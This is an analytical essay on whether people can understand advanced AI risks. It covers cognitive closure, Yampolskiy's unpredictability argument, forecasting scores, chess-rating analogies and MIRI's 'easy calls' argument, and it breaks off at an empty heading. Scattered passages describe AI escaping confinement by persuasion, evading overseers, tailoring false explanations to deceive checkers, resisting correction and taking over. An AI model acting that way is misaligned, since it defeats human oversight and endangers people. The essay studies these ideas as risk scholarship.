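# Can people understand the risks of AI? Human cognitive limits and the people who must manage the technology

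## What the claim says and what it means to understand a risk

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm. Criminals or governments could use it as a weapon, its developers could lose control of it, and it could disrupt economies and political systems faster than they can adjust. Most writers on these dangers ask how likely they are or what to do about them. A smaller number ask whether human beings can understand them at all. Some writers doubt that we can. They argue that people make sense of a new danger through concepts and experiences they already have, and that advanced AI resembles nothing in those, so the people in charge of its risks are trying to manage something they cannot grasp.

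This doubt is better treated as a group of related claims than as a doctrine with one founding text. A recent example comes from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which regularly asks experts what they expect of digital technology. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), the center invited more than 4,000 experts to say how people would cope with a much larger role for AI. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, 386 answered at least one question and 251 wrote a reply in their own words.

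Severin Field (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Louisville who has worked on disagreement among experts about AI risk, wrote one of the replies. He says he is one of the few people who try to picture AI systems that out-think humans and run much of the world economy, and he finds this uncomfortable. "Such massive change can be unimaginable," he writes, comparing it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which no outside observer can see. He can still name the risks that worry him: autonomous weapons, social control by authoritarian governments, and humans falling so far behind AI that they lose control. But he cannot foresee when transformative AI will arrive or what it will look like, and he advises everyone to keep wide error margins.

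The center did not choose its invitees at random, and fewer than one in ten replied, so the canvass is good evidence that informed people hold such views but poor evidence of how many do. The questions with fixed answers help little here because they concerned timing, influence, satisfaction and resilience. The 45% of respondents who said that people will be only "a little" or "not at all" resilient were judging how well people would cope, not whether they would understand what they were coping with.

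Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want citizens to press for AI regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they ask why warnings of extinction have not led people to do so. Part of their answer is that takeover scenarios have "no precedent in human experience". Nobody has lived through anything like swarms of tiny machines taking bodies apart molecule by molecule, or a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) crowding people out with projects they cannot understand, so these dangers feel abstract and accepting them feels like a leap of faith.

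Their conclusion is about engagement. Extinction was the weakest theme in their message tests, and they suggest in a footnote that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with it". They do not address whether a person who will not engage with a warning is also unable to understand it. They even credit films such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator* with helping audiences understand catastrophic risks, though with a distorted picture of what the machines can do.

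### The argument step by step

Behind these remarks lies a piece of reasoning that none of the writers spells out from end to end:

1. People understand new things through concepts and cases that they draw from experience.
2. The gravest effects of AI resemble nothing in that experience.
3. So the people who must manage those effects cannot understand them.
4. So they cannot manage them.

In his reply to the Elon canvass, published in *The Essays–Chapter 10*, the Canadian telecommunications consultant Garth Graham uses the early motor car to illustrate the reliance on experience. People called it a "horseless carriage" and so grouped it with the transport they knew. The name was accurate but left out the effects that mattered most, on how people used land and organised their societies. Graham thinks people who use a chatbot only to get a particular answer are making the same mistake about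 AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point using the self-reference effect, a finding from experimental psychology that people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. They argue that the public is indifferent to AI takeover because nobody can relate it to anything in their own lives. However, the effect concerns memory, while the premise in the argument concerns comprehension.

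Every new thing resembles older things in some respects, so the premise about novelty depends on how close a precedent has to be. Trippenbach and colleagues supply a usable standard when they discuss nuclear war. A danger has a precedent if people can imagine it as a larger version of something they remember. An all-out nuclear war had never happened in 1983, when the film *The Day After* changed public opinion about nuclear weapons, but its audiences knew the pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people still remembered the firebombed cities of the Second World War. Trippenbach and colleagues think an AI takeover has no such precedent.

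In a BBC Radio 4 interview reported by ZME Science, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks laid the foundation for current AI systems, said, "We've never had to deal with things more intelligent than ourselves before." He then asked how many examples anyone knows of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

The argument that AI's novelty makes people unable to understand its risks has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, no amount of teaching would help, because the human mind cannot form the necessary concepts. Philosophers call this cognitive closure, and an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) raises the possibility that some risks are beyond human knowledge, just as others are beyond a chipmunk's. In the weak form, people could understand the risks, but only with effort, and perhaps only after the important decisions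 had been made. The views of Field and of Trippenbach and colleagues are closer to the weak form.

An article in the science magazine Nautilus reaches the same conclusion without appealing to experience. It argues that people would have to be as intelligent as a superintelligence to know what it would do in pursuit of its goals. They would not be, so they could not check their conclusions about its plans. Hinton raises a similar worry about the builders of complex AI systems, even though they know roughly how those systems work. Once the process gets really complicated, he said in remarks carried by Fox News, "we don't actually know what's going on".

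The claim also assumes that people cannot manage what they do not understand. The Nautilus article contains a demanding version of this assumption, that with stakes so high, merely probabilistic confidence in one's ability to explain and predict an AI is unacceptable. David Krieger, a philosopher in Lucerne who took part in the Elon canvass, rejects the assumption. Coping with AI "does not mean understanding every algorithm", in the words Anderson and Rainie print above his reply. It means demanding accountability from institutions and taking part in the design of rules. Roger Spitz, a futurist in the same collection, thinks ignorance is dangerous even without superintelligence. He fears that people will come to rely on systems they do not understand and stop taking part in decisions altogether, a condition he calls "superstupidity".

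### Four things "understanding a risk" can mean

The argument infers from people's experience that they cannot understand the risks of AI, and from that inability that they will mismanage the technology. If "understand" changes meaning between these steps, the second conclusion does not follow from the first. Understanding a risk can mean forming the concept of a danger, estimating how likely and how soon it is, appreciating its size, or knowing enough to choose a protective measure.

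A person can have one of these without the others, as the example of a pandemic shows. A ten-year-old can form the concept of an infection that passes from person to person until it has reached most of the world, but has no idea whether the chance of one in the next decade is 2% or 50%. An actuary with a list of the dates of past pandemics can give a defensible figure while knowing almost nothing about viruses. Both may lack any feeling for how large the harm would be. A person can learn that one outbreak would kill 70,000 people and another 7 million, and dread the two about equally, which psychologists call scope neglect.

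Choosing a measure against a risk is separate from knowing the risk's cause or taking it seriously. In the autumn of 1918, many American cities closed schools and theatres against influenza, which doctors widely blamed on a bacterium. Researchers did not isolate the human influenza virus until 1933, but officials still had good reason to keep people apart because they could see that the sick infected the healthy. In early 2020, specialists who knew what a coronavirus was and took the danger seriously disagreed about whether the general public should wear masks.

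Some of these abilities depend on others. Bogdan (2026), in a personal essay on the limits of human models of reality, argues that judging likelihood depends on having the concept: "You cannot assign a probability to a variable you cannot imagine." The essay connects this with the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where one knows the odds, as with a die, and uncertainty, where one does not. A forecaster can partly get around the problem by assigning a probability to a leftover class, such as "a catastrophe from some cause not on the list", but no one can tell from that number what to guard against.

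Having the concept of losing control over AI means knowing what it would mean for a system to pursue goals its makers did not intend and to resist correction. Estimating the likelihood means giving a probability and a date. To appreciate the size of the risk, a person has to feel the difference between a failure that sets a company back a week and one that destroys humanity's future. And someone can have good reasons to want an independent safety audit before a system's release even if they can't say what the auditors will find. Field's difficulty is mainly with dates and details. The public that Trippenbach and colleagues describe has trouble feeling how serious the danger is. Only the chipmunk comparison concerns the concept itself.

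### Who has to understand, and which risks

"The people who must manage" AI include several groups. Developers decide what to train, which tests to run and when to release a system. Regulators write the detailed rules, inspect, and impose penalties. Legislators set regulators' powers and budgets. Voters choose the legislators, and how much attention voters give an issue also affects policy. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which elites and institutions, rather than a popular mandate, mostly settle policy on issues that the public does not rank as important.

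The respondents to the Elon canvass divide the work along similar lines. Their proposals for governments include international treaties, "red lines" for what AI may do, and mandatory independent audits before deployment. They want developers to add stop points that make human overseers pause and reflect. A group can need one kind of understanding without needing another. A voter who cannot explain how a neural network learns may still be able to judge whether a law on audits is worth having, while the engineer who designs the audit has to know a good deal about how the system works and what could go wrong.

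Misuse means people doing deliberate harm with AI, for instance with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Loss of control means AI systems acting against the wishes of everyone meant to direct them, up to and including a takeover. Economic and political upheaval covers mass unemployment, the concentration of wealth among the owners of capital and data centres, and the gradual shift of decisions from people to machines; 56% of Anderson and Rainie's respondents expect a more advanced AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Some of these dangers are stranger than others. In the forum post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, the writer is frightened by the thought of a bad actor policing the public with drones, but is unmoved by the usual comparisons of a superintelligence to a market or to the chess program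 Stockfish, because stretching them to cover every kind of action seems laughable. The premise about novelty therefore applies most strongly to loss of control.

### Scoring judgements of likelihood

Understanding a risk can mean several things, and estimating its likelihood is the easiest of them to score. One of the two standard measures forecasters use is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them happen.

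The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far forecasts lie from outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For each question one takes the difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, squares it, and averages the results over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

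A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an average score of 0.21, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Suppose a second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better average score, 0.09.

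Both measures need many events, but the gravest AI catastrophes could happen at most once. Hinton told the BBC that the chance of an AI apocalypse was 10% to 20%, according to ZME Science. Suppose someone sets a deadline and it passes without a catastrophe. A 10% forecast would then score 0.01 and a 20% forecast 0.04, but a single outcome cannot show which forecast was sounder.

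## The view that some AI dangers lie beyond human concepts

The strong form of the doubt about whether people can understand AI's risks is that nobody can conceive of some of the dangers, however long they study. By contrast, people who argue over whether the chance of an AI apocalypse is 10% or 20% must have some idea of what the apocalypse would be.

The case for this view is that human brains evolved to keep people alive and reproducing, and like other organs they do some jobs well and others not at all. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the concepts they can form covered everything that exists. A superintelligence might have more concepts than people do, or just different ones, and might use them to act in ways that people would not recognise even while watching. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Arbital, an online reference work on making AI systems pursue the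 goals people intend, on such an agent. Arbital describes the agent's winning options as ones that people "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance".

### Cognitive closure

The standard definition of cognitive closure comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* A type of mind *M* is cognitively closed to a property *P* if and only if the procedures *M* has for forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of *P*". A mind can be closed to a theory in the same way. In McGinn's example, a monkey's mind is closed to the property of being an electron. Electrons are real even though monkeys cannot think of them, and McGinn sees no guarantee that human minds can grasp everything real either.

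He also describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds work. Such a mind could never conceive of atoms. But if it were fairly intelligent, it might notice that the physical world needed explaining and remain puzzled forever. A mind can therefore be aware of a question whose answer it cannot grasp.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes "problems", which humans could in principle solve, from "mysteries", which human biology prevents them from solving. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, points out that the mechanism of heredity was an unsolved problem, not a mystery, before the structure of DNA was discovered. Mysteries differ from one organism to another. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, gives the example of rats, which no amount of training can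 teach to run a maze based on prime numbers, because they lack the concept. He considers it a truism that humans have limits of the same kind. The genes that let a body grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and he sees no reason why minds should be different.

Agreeing that human understanding has limits is easier than showing that a particular matter lies beyond them. McGinn, who wrote about how the brain produces consciousness, admitted that his general remarks established only a possibility, and he called centuries of failure to solve the problem "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He therefore made arguments specific to consciousness, for instance that looking inward acquaints people with their conscious states but never with the link between those states and the brain. A comparable argument about AI would have to identify some effect of AI and explain why every route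 to understanding it fails.

### Torres's unknowable catastrophes

In *A New Doomsday Argument*, the IEET essay with the chipmunk, Torres (2016) extends the idea of cognitive closure from philosophical puzzles to threats to human survival. The chipmunk lives among supervolcanoes, asteroids and gamma-ray bursts that it cannot conceive of, and it has no idea that it is missing anything. Torres thinks people too could be surrounded by a "vast swarm" of risks they cannot suspect.

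The essay distinguishes two ways in which a risk can be unknowable. Some risks are unknowable to a certain kind of mind, which could not discover them through any amount of science. Others are unknowable only for now, because science has not yet produced the theory that would reveal them. Torres imagines an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, whose danger becomes visible only with a "Theory X" that physicists will not have for ten years. If the experiment is due in six years, they would have to develop the theory faster to see the danger in time. However hard they worked, they could not develop a "Theory Z" built on concepts that no human can form.

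Torres's real example of the second kind is a poor one. Torres writes that scientists of the early twentieth century could not have known that burning fossil fuels changes the climate. But in 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had already calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 or 6 °C. The idea was available but few people took it seriously, which is a much more ordinary failing than either of the two Torres describes. It is easy to assume that a danger people ignored was one they could not have understood, and presumably we can make the same mistake about future dangers.

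Torres recommends faster science to address risks that are unknown for now, and building a superintelligence that could detect risks humans cannot conceive of. The second recommendation is circular when the superintelligence is itself the danger, because people would have to build it to learn what its dangers are.

The chipmunk comparison also leaves out an important difference, which is that Torres and anyone who reads the essay can consider that something beyond their understanding might kill them, while a chipmunk cannot. People are closer to McGinn's puzzled mind, which knows that there is something it has not explained.

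### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tries to do better than analogy. He defines the unpredictability of AI as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even when they know its final goals. He then offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
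2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

Predicting a system's decisions lets a person match its performance only if they predict every decision correctly and in time to act on it. A beginner at chess can often see that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen, but still can't play as well as the grandmaster.

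In the third step, intelligence depends only on which decisions a person can produce, whatever the means. But an engineer could predict a program's behaviour perfectly by running an exact copy on the same inputs, without becoming any more intelligent. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that the copy did the thinking, but then the proof applies only to people working without such help. He also cites Stephen Wolfram's claim that the behaviour of some complex programs cannot be known without running them, and people might want to avoid running a dangerous system.

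Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction shows at most that nobody can predict all of a system's decisions. An observer who foresaw 999 decisions out of 1,000 would be consistent with the proof. Yampolskiy accepts that unpredictability does not rule out better-than-random statistical analysis, although he thinks such analysis will do worse as systems become more advanced and enter new domains. He concludes that completely safe AI is impossible, but that people can still work towards safer AI.

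The proof still gives some reason for concern. The one decision in a thousand that nobody foresaw may be the one that does the damage, and a system trying to evade its overseers would look for moves they had not considered. But the proof gives no estimate of how often that would happen.

Unpredictability also has little to do with a lack of concepts. A system's makers can have the concepts to describe everything in it and still be unable to predict what it will do. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, one of Yampolskiy's examples, knew all the rules and could predict the outcome it would try to bring about, but they did not know which move it would make next.

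Incomprehensibility comes closer to closure. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines it as the inability of any human to completely understand a 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system. Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists every fact and every weight in the network is accurate but useless to the applicant. One that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted. He concludes that no explanation of anything non-trivial can be both accurate and understandable.

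That standard rules out too much. Nobody could give a complete and exact account of why a bridge stands up if it had to include every atom, yet engineers understand bridges well enough to build them. In the mortgage case, people understand each of the hundred facts, but there are too many for them to handle.

Yampolskiy has another argument that does concern concepts. He suggests that every idea requires some minimum intelligence to understand, and that nobody can understand an idea requiring an IQ above 250 because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ ranks people against one another. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, a score so rare that no one could find people on whom to calibrate a test. It is therefore hard to say what it would mean for an idea to require that score. Some ideas may still be too hard for any human, but that is the claim in dispute,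 and the IQ figure doesn't support it.

### Notation, instruments and other people

Vlerick, a philosopher, accepts that biology constrains human thought but denies that closure follows. He thinks defenders of closure confuse a way of representing something with the thing itself. One creature might locate a point in space by its coordinates, and another by dividing a grid into smaller and smaller frames. Neither may be able to think as the other does, yet both can find the same point. Similarly, an alien scientist could have theories that no human will ever follow, and humans might still describe the same facts in their own way.

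Vlerick also objects that defenders of closure judge the human mind without its tools. A ten-year-old with pencil and paper can solve sums that an adult could not do in their head, and physicists rely on telescopes, computers, mathematics and the work of earlier generations. McGinn once compared the limits of the intellect with the human inability to fly, and Vlerick replies that people do fly in aeroplanes.

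McGinn might reply that this is a difference of kind, and that no amount of computing power will explain consciousness. Vlerick anticipates this reply and answers that tools also change how people reason. Kant argued that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as absolute, but mathematics helped Einstein conceive of them differently.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as understanding. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having a true account of something from feeling that the account makes sense. Physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe a particle in two places at once and get the right answers, even if no one ever finds the idea natural. Chomsky makes a similar point about gravity. Newton thought it absurd that one body should act on another across empty space, and his successors gave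 up trying to make the world conceivable and settled for theories they could work with. Chomsky thinks this lowered science's goals. But a workable theory is usually enough for someone who has to manage a risk. Harbour masters, for example, use tide tables based on Newton's theory of gravity every day.

None of this proves that tools can make everything understandable to people. In a footnote, Vlerick and Boudry say that they have refuted McGinn's argument but have not shown that the human mind can grasp everything. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis 2020) tries to shift the burden of proof. It argues that, because people can keep combining such tools without a fixed limit, anyone who declares something a mystery must show that no possible combination would bring us closer to a solution.

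This seems fair in philosophy, where people can wait for an answer. It is less fair when a company is about to release a dangerous system, because it is reasonable to ask the company to show that the necessary tools already exist. Kant published his view of space and time in 1781, and Einstein's first paper on relativity appeared in 1905. A regulator who needed Einstein's idea between those dates would have been no better off than one who was incapable of understanding it.

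### Whether people can understand whatever can be explained

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Vlerick. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. Part of his reasoning comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that another computer can, given enough memory and time. Deutsch holds that human minds are universal in a similar way, so another intelligence could be faster and have more memory, but it could not have a type of understanding that people lack. People can add speed and memory by building machines. He sees little difference between believing in a reality that reason can never reach and believing in the supernatural.

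Chomsky replies that progress can be infinite and still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek, and there are infinitely many integers, but they leave out most real numbers. The comparison with English somewhat helps the other side, because nearly anything that can be said in Greek can be said in English, which is Vlerick's point about representations. The comparison with integers is better because it shows that a search can go on for ever and still miss things, though whether science is such a search remains open.

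In reply, Yampolskiy grants that people might follow a superintelligence's explanations if they had infinite time, but points out that their attention span is limited and their short-term memory holds about seven items. Deutsch's argument also doesn't show that being able to carry out a calculation means understanding it. Someone could spend thousands of years working through a large neural network with pencil and paper and learn nothing about why it rejected a mortgage application. Even if Deutsch is right about what people can eventually understand, those who must make decisions about AI have limited time to understand it.

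People may not have to work everything out themselves, though, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 gives 8,051 takes one multiplication. A computer can quickly check proposed solutions to any problem in a large class called NP. Most computer scientists believe, although nobody has proved it, that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. If AI safety is similar, people could check plans that they could never have devised.

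Yampolskiy accepts part of the point, saying that understanding an idea takes less intelligence than inventing it. For example, a chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves, which a decent player could follow. But he adds that other proofs may be too long for anyone to read or too complex to grasp, and that an advanced system could tailor a false explanation to the reader's weaknesses.

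It is also harder to check that a plan is safe than to check a result in chess, which has fixed rules and an agreed definition of checkmate. The claim that a plan will do no serious harm covers everything that might happen afterwards, and there may be no short demonstration of it for anyone to check. If some harm did fall under no human concept, the people checking the plan would not know to ask about it.

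### What inconceivable risks do to an estimate

Torres believes that closure should make people more pessimistic. Torres argues that the 3.5-billion-year history of life on Earth doesn't show that hidden catastrophes are rare. Survivors will always find a history of survival, however common such catastrophes are, because nobody is left to observe the planets where they ended all life. The essay concludes that people should raise their estimates of the probability of total annihilation, "whatever they happen to be".

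Torres's argument does not determine how far people should raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. It removes a reason for thinking that the chance of catastrophe from inconceivable causes, *u*, is small, but gives no reason for thinking that it is large. If someone puts the chance of catastrophe from all known causes at 10%, and the two chances are independent, the total is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − *u*). The argument is compatible with a *u* of 0.1%, 1% or 50%, which would make the total 10.09%, 10.9% or 55%, respectively.

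Factors that nobody can conceive of could raise or lower the total risk, since they may include obstacles to the familiar dangers as well as new dangers. If one such obstacle halved the known risk from 10% to 5% and *u* were 1%, the total would be about 6%. A forecaster who had already set aside some probability for causes not on the list has no obvious reason to set aside more after reading Torres.

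The point about survivors also has a partial answer, in Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom's *Is a doomsday catastrophe likely?* (2005). They reasoned that if natural events that sterilise planets were frequent, intelligent observers would mostly find themselves on planets that formed early. Earth formed rather late, and from this they calculated that such events happen less than about once in a billion years. We can learn little about AI from either this result or the record of survival, because AI did not exist for nearly all of that time.

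### Dangers that nobody happened to think of

The historical evidence that people overlook possibilities is firmer than the evidence that they are unable to conceive of them. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford examined nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child. Stanford argues that Darwin failed to conceive of a different possibility, that parent and child resemble each other because both grew from hereditary material passed down the line. That idea also fitted the evidence of the time. Stanford finds that scientists repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, and that later scientists accepted one that had not occurred to their predecessors. He infers that many of today's fundamental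 theories probably have serious alternatives that nobody has yet conceived.

This argument generalizes from past cases, and it may apply less well today because there are far more scientists than in 1868, with better instruments. On the other hand, nobody has a settled theory of how very capable AI systems will behave, so the study of AI may be closer to Darwin's position than to that of modern chemistry. Stanford's cases do not support closure, since in every one of them somebody eventually had the missing idea. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital, that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, but this does not support closure either, because a tenth-century scholar with a patient teacher could have learned chemistry.

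The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, held at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, is an example of an unconceived possibility. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it yielded about 15.

The fuel was lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron strikes it, and the tritium then fuses with the heavy hydrogen. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, and the bomb's fusion reactions released plenty of these fast neutrons. The extra tritium led to more fusion, which in turn caused more fission in the bomb's uranium. Fallout reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik and the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon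 No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September.

The designers had every concept they needed. They knew about isotopes, neutrons and tritium, and any of them would have understood the mistake within minutes if a colleague had pointed it out. A better measurement of lithium-7's reactions with fast neutrons would have revealed it before the test. Koon, another bomb in the same series of tests, produced only about a tenth of its predicted yield of roughly 1 megaton.

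AI research has had small surprises of the same sort. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects cases in which evolving programs did things their makers had not thought of. Researchers who selected simulated creatures for speed got tall ones that moved fast by falling over. They had not predicted this, but they understood it once they saw it. These were very simple systems, so they are weak evidence about a superintelligence.

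Reasoning from such cases is limited because people can list only the surprises they managed to explain, which excludes any danger that humans cannot understand. Such a danger would look like an accident that nobody could explain even after years of investigation with good instruments and full records. Neither Torres nor Yampolskiy gives an example of an accident like this involving AI.

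## The view that the danger can be known in outline though not in detail

A person who cannot predict what an advanced AI will do may still be able to predict the outcome. People who take this view agree with the pessimists that nobody can foresee the particular actions of a much more intelligent system, but they think people can still understand the danger.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University, ran into the difficulty when he tried to write a science fiction story about intelligence amplified beyond the human level. The editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with Vinge's account of the rejection.

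Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applied the same difficulty to history. He expected technology to produce minds more intelligent than any human, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such minds would design even more intelligent ones, and progress would speed up beyond any hope of control. He called this the Singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two afterward, or even a day or two.

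Yet Vinge made many predictions about the period after that point, so he evidently thought that people could say something about a world they could not foresee in detail. He thought that laws against building superhuman minds would fail, because the advantages were so great that someone else would build them first. He also thought that such a mind would talk its way out of any physical confinement, and that humanity might become extinct. He believed that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes separate minds that exchange very little information, but that some notions of ethics would still apply.

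### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts Vinge's point about particular actions but rejects the broader conclusion. His essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a friend driving a passenger to the airport in a city the passenger does not know. The passenger cannot tell whether the next turn will be left or right, but is confident that they will reach the airport.

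Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer grows less sure of its exact actions and more sure of where they will lead. The page adds that this "rejects the claim that we are epistemically helpless" about minds smarter than our own.

A person can know more about how a chess game will end than about the moves that lead there. Arbital explains how with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a human player writes down a probability for every legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities.

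The player assigns the same probabilities to either machine's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move the player thought unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason the player missed, whereas such a move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. A player who could work out every consequence of the rules would not expect different results from the same move probabilities, because the probabilities of the moves would then determine the probability of the result.

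### The numbers for chess

Chess ratings put a figure on this confidence. In the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. The weaker player's expected score in a game depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Two equal players each expect 0.5 points a game. A player 200 rating points behind expects 0.24, and one 400 behind expects 0.09. With a gap of 700, 10^(700/400) is about 56, so the weaker player expects 1/57, or about 0.017. Over a hundred games, that is about the same as three or four draws and no wins.

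The result of a match is even more certain than that of a single game. If every game ends in a win or a loss and the games are independent, the weaker player's chance of winning more than half of ten games is about 6 in a billion. That player still cannot foresee the moves. A typical position allows about 30 moves, so three moves by each side can produce some 700 million sequences.

Gaps of this size exist between people and machines. *Just how good are modern chess computers* puts the engine Stockfish 8 at 3378 or higher, at least 700 points above a grandmaster rated 2678. The comparison is rough because engines and people seldom play each other in rated games.

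### What the chess example assumes

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had set it. The rules of chess never change, and both players can see the whole board. The ratings also can't be calculated without results from past games. After each game a player's rating changes by *K* × (actual score − expected score), where *K* is a constant such as 20. If the player who is 700 points behind draws, the rating rises by 20 × (0.5 − 0.017), or nearly 10 points.

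In chess, the two sides also begin with equal forces. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes beating Stockfish when it started without its queen. He avoided complications and exchanged pieces at every opportunity until his extra queen decided the game. Stockfish is a poor test of how far skill can make up for missing pieces, since it does not set traps suited to weak opponents, and engines trained to play without a queen do better. Still, predicting the winner requires knowing what each side starts with as well as how good it is. In a conflict between people and an AI, what each side started with would depend heavily on how much people had already handed over to the AI.

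Of these assumptions, that of a known goal is the hardest to apply to AI, because Yudkowsky does not expect anyone to know what a superintelligence will want. Arbital's answer is that some steps are useful for almost any goal, which is called instrumental convergence. In its example, people who found a giant alien machine might recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity, and conclude that the machine had an intelligent designer, without knowing what the electricity was for. By the same reasoning, an observer could expect a capable AI to acquire energy and computers whatever its goal.

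### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, rely on this idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose introduction is called "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the hard calls include the strategy a superintelligence would use against humanity and the technologies it would invent. The book treats its victory as an easy call. On the book's website, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* compares this to chess, where Yudkowsky and Soares could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17 but could easily predict that it would beat them.

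In a passage of their book quoted in *Book review*, Yudkowsky and Soares also say it is relatively easy to notice that the laws of physics allow something and to predict that someone will eventually do it, but much harder to predict when. The history of computer chess supports them. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov in a match until 1997. Some possible things, though, stay undone for a long time. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has yet confirmed the birth of a cloned human, partly because many countries forbid human cloning.

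In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes another of the book's examples, a lottery ticket. Nobody can predict which numbers will come up, but the buyer will almost certainly lose. This prediction is easy for a different reason from the one in chess. Stockfish wins because it chooses moves that lead towards a win, while the ticket loses because there are vastly more losing combinations than winning ones.

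Yudkowsky and Soares need a prediction like the chess one to show that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, and one like the lottery one to show that what it wanted would be bad for people. To support the second, they argue that very few of the motives that training might produce would be compatible with human flourishing. They compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy.

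But training does not choose an AI's motives at random, the way a lottery draws its numbers. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a version of this objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Evolution can influence a brain only through the genes, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every number in the network directly. They therefore expect a much closer match between what developers train for and what they get. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Their objection is still a good one, because counting possible motives shows little until someone has also shown how likely training is to produce each of them.

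### Splitting the danger into premises

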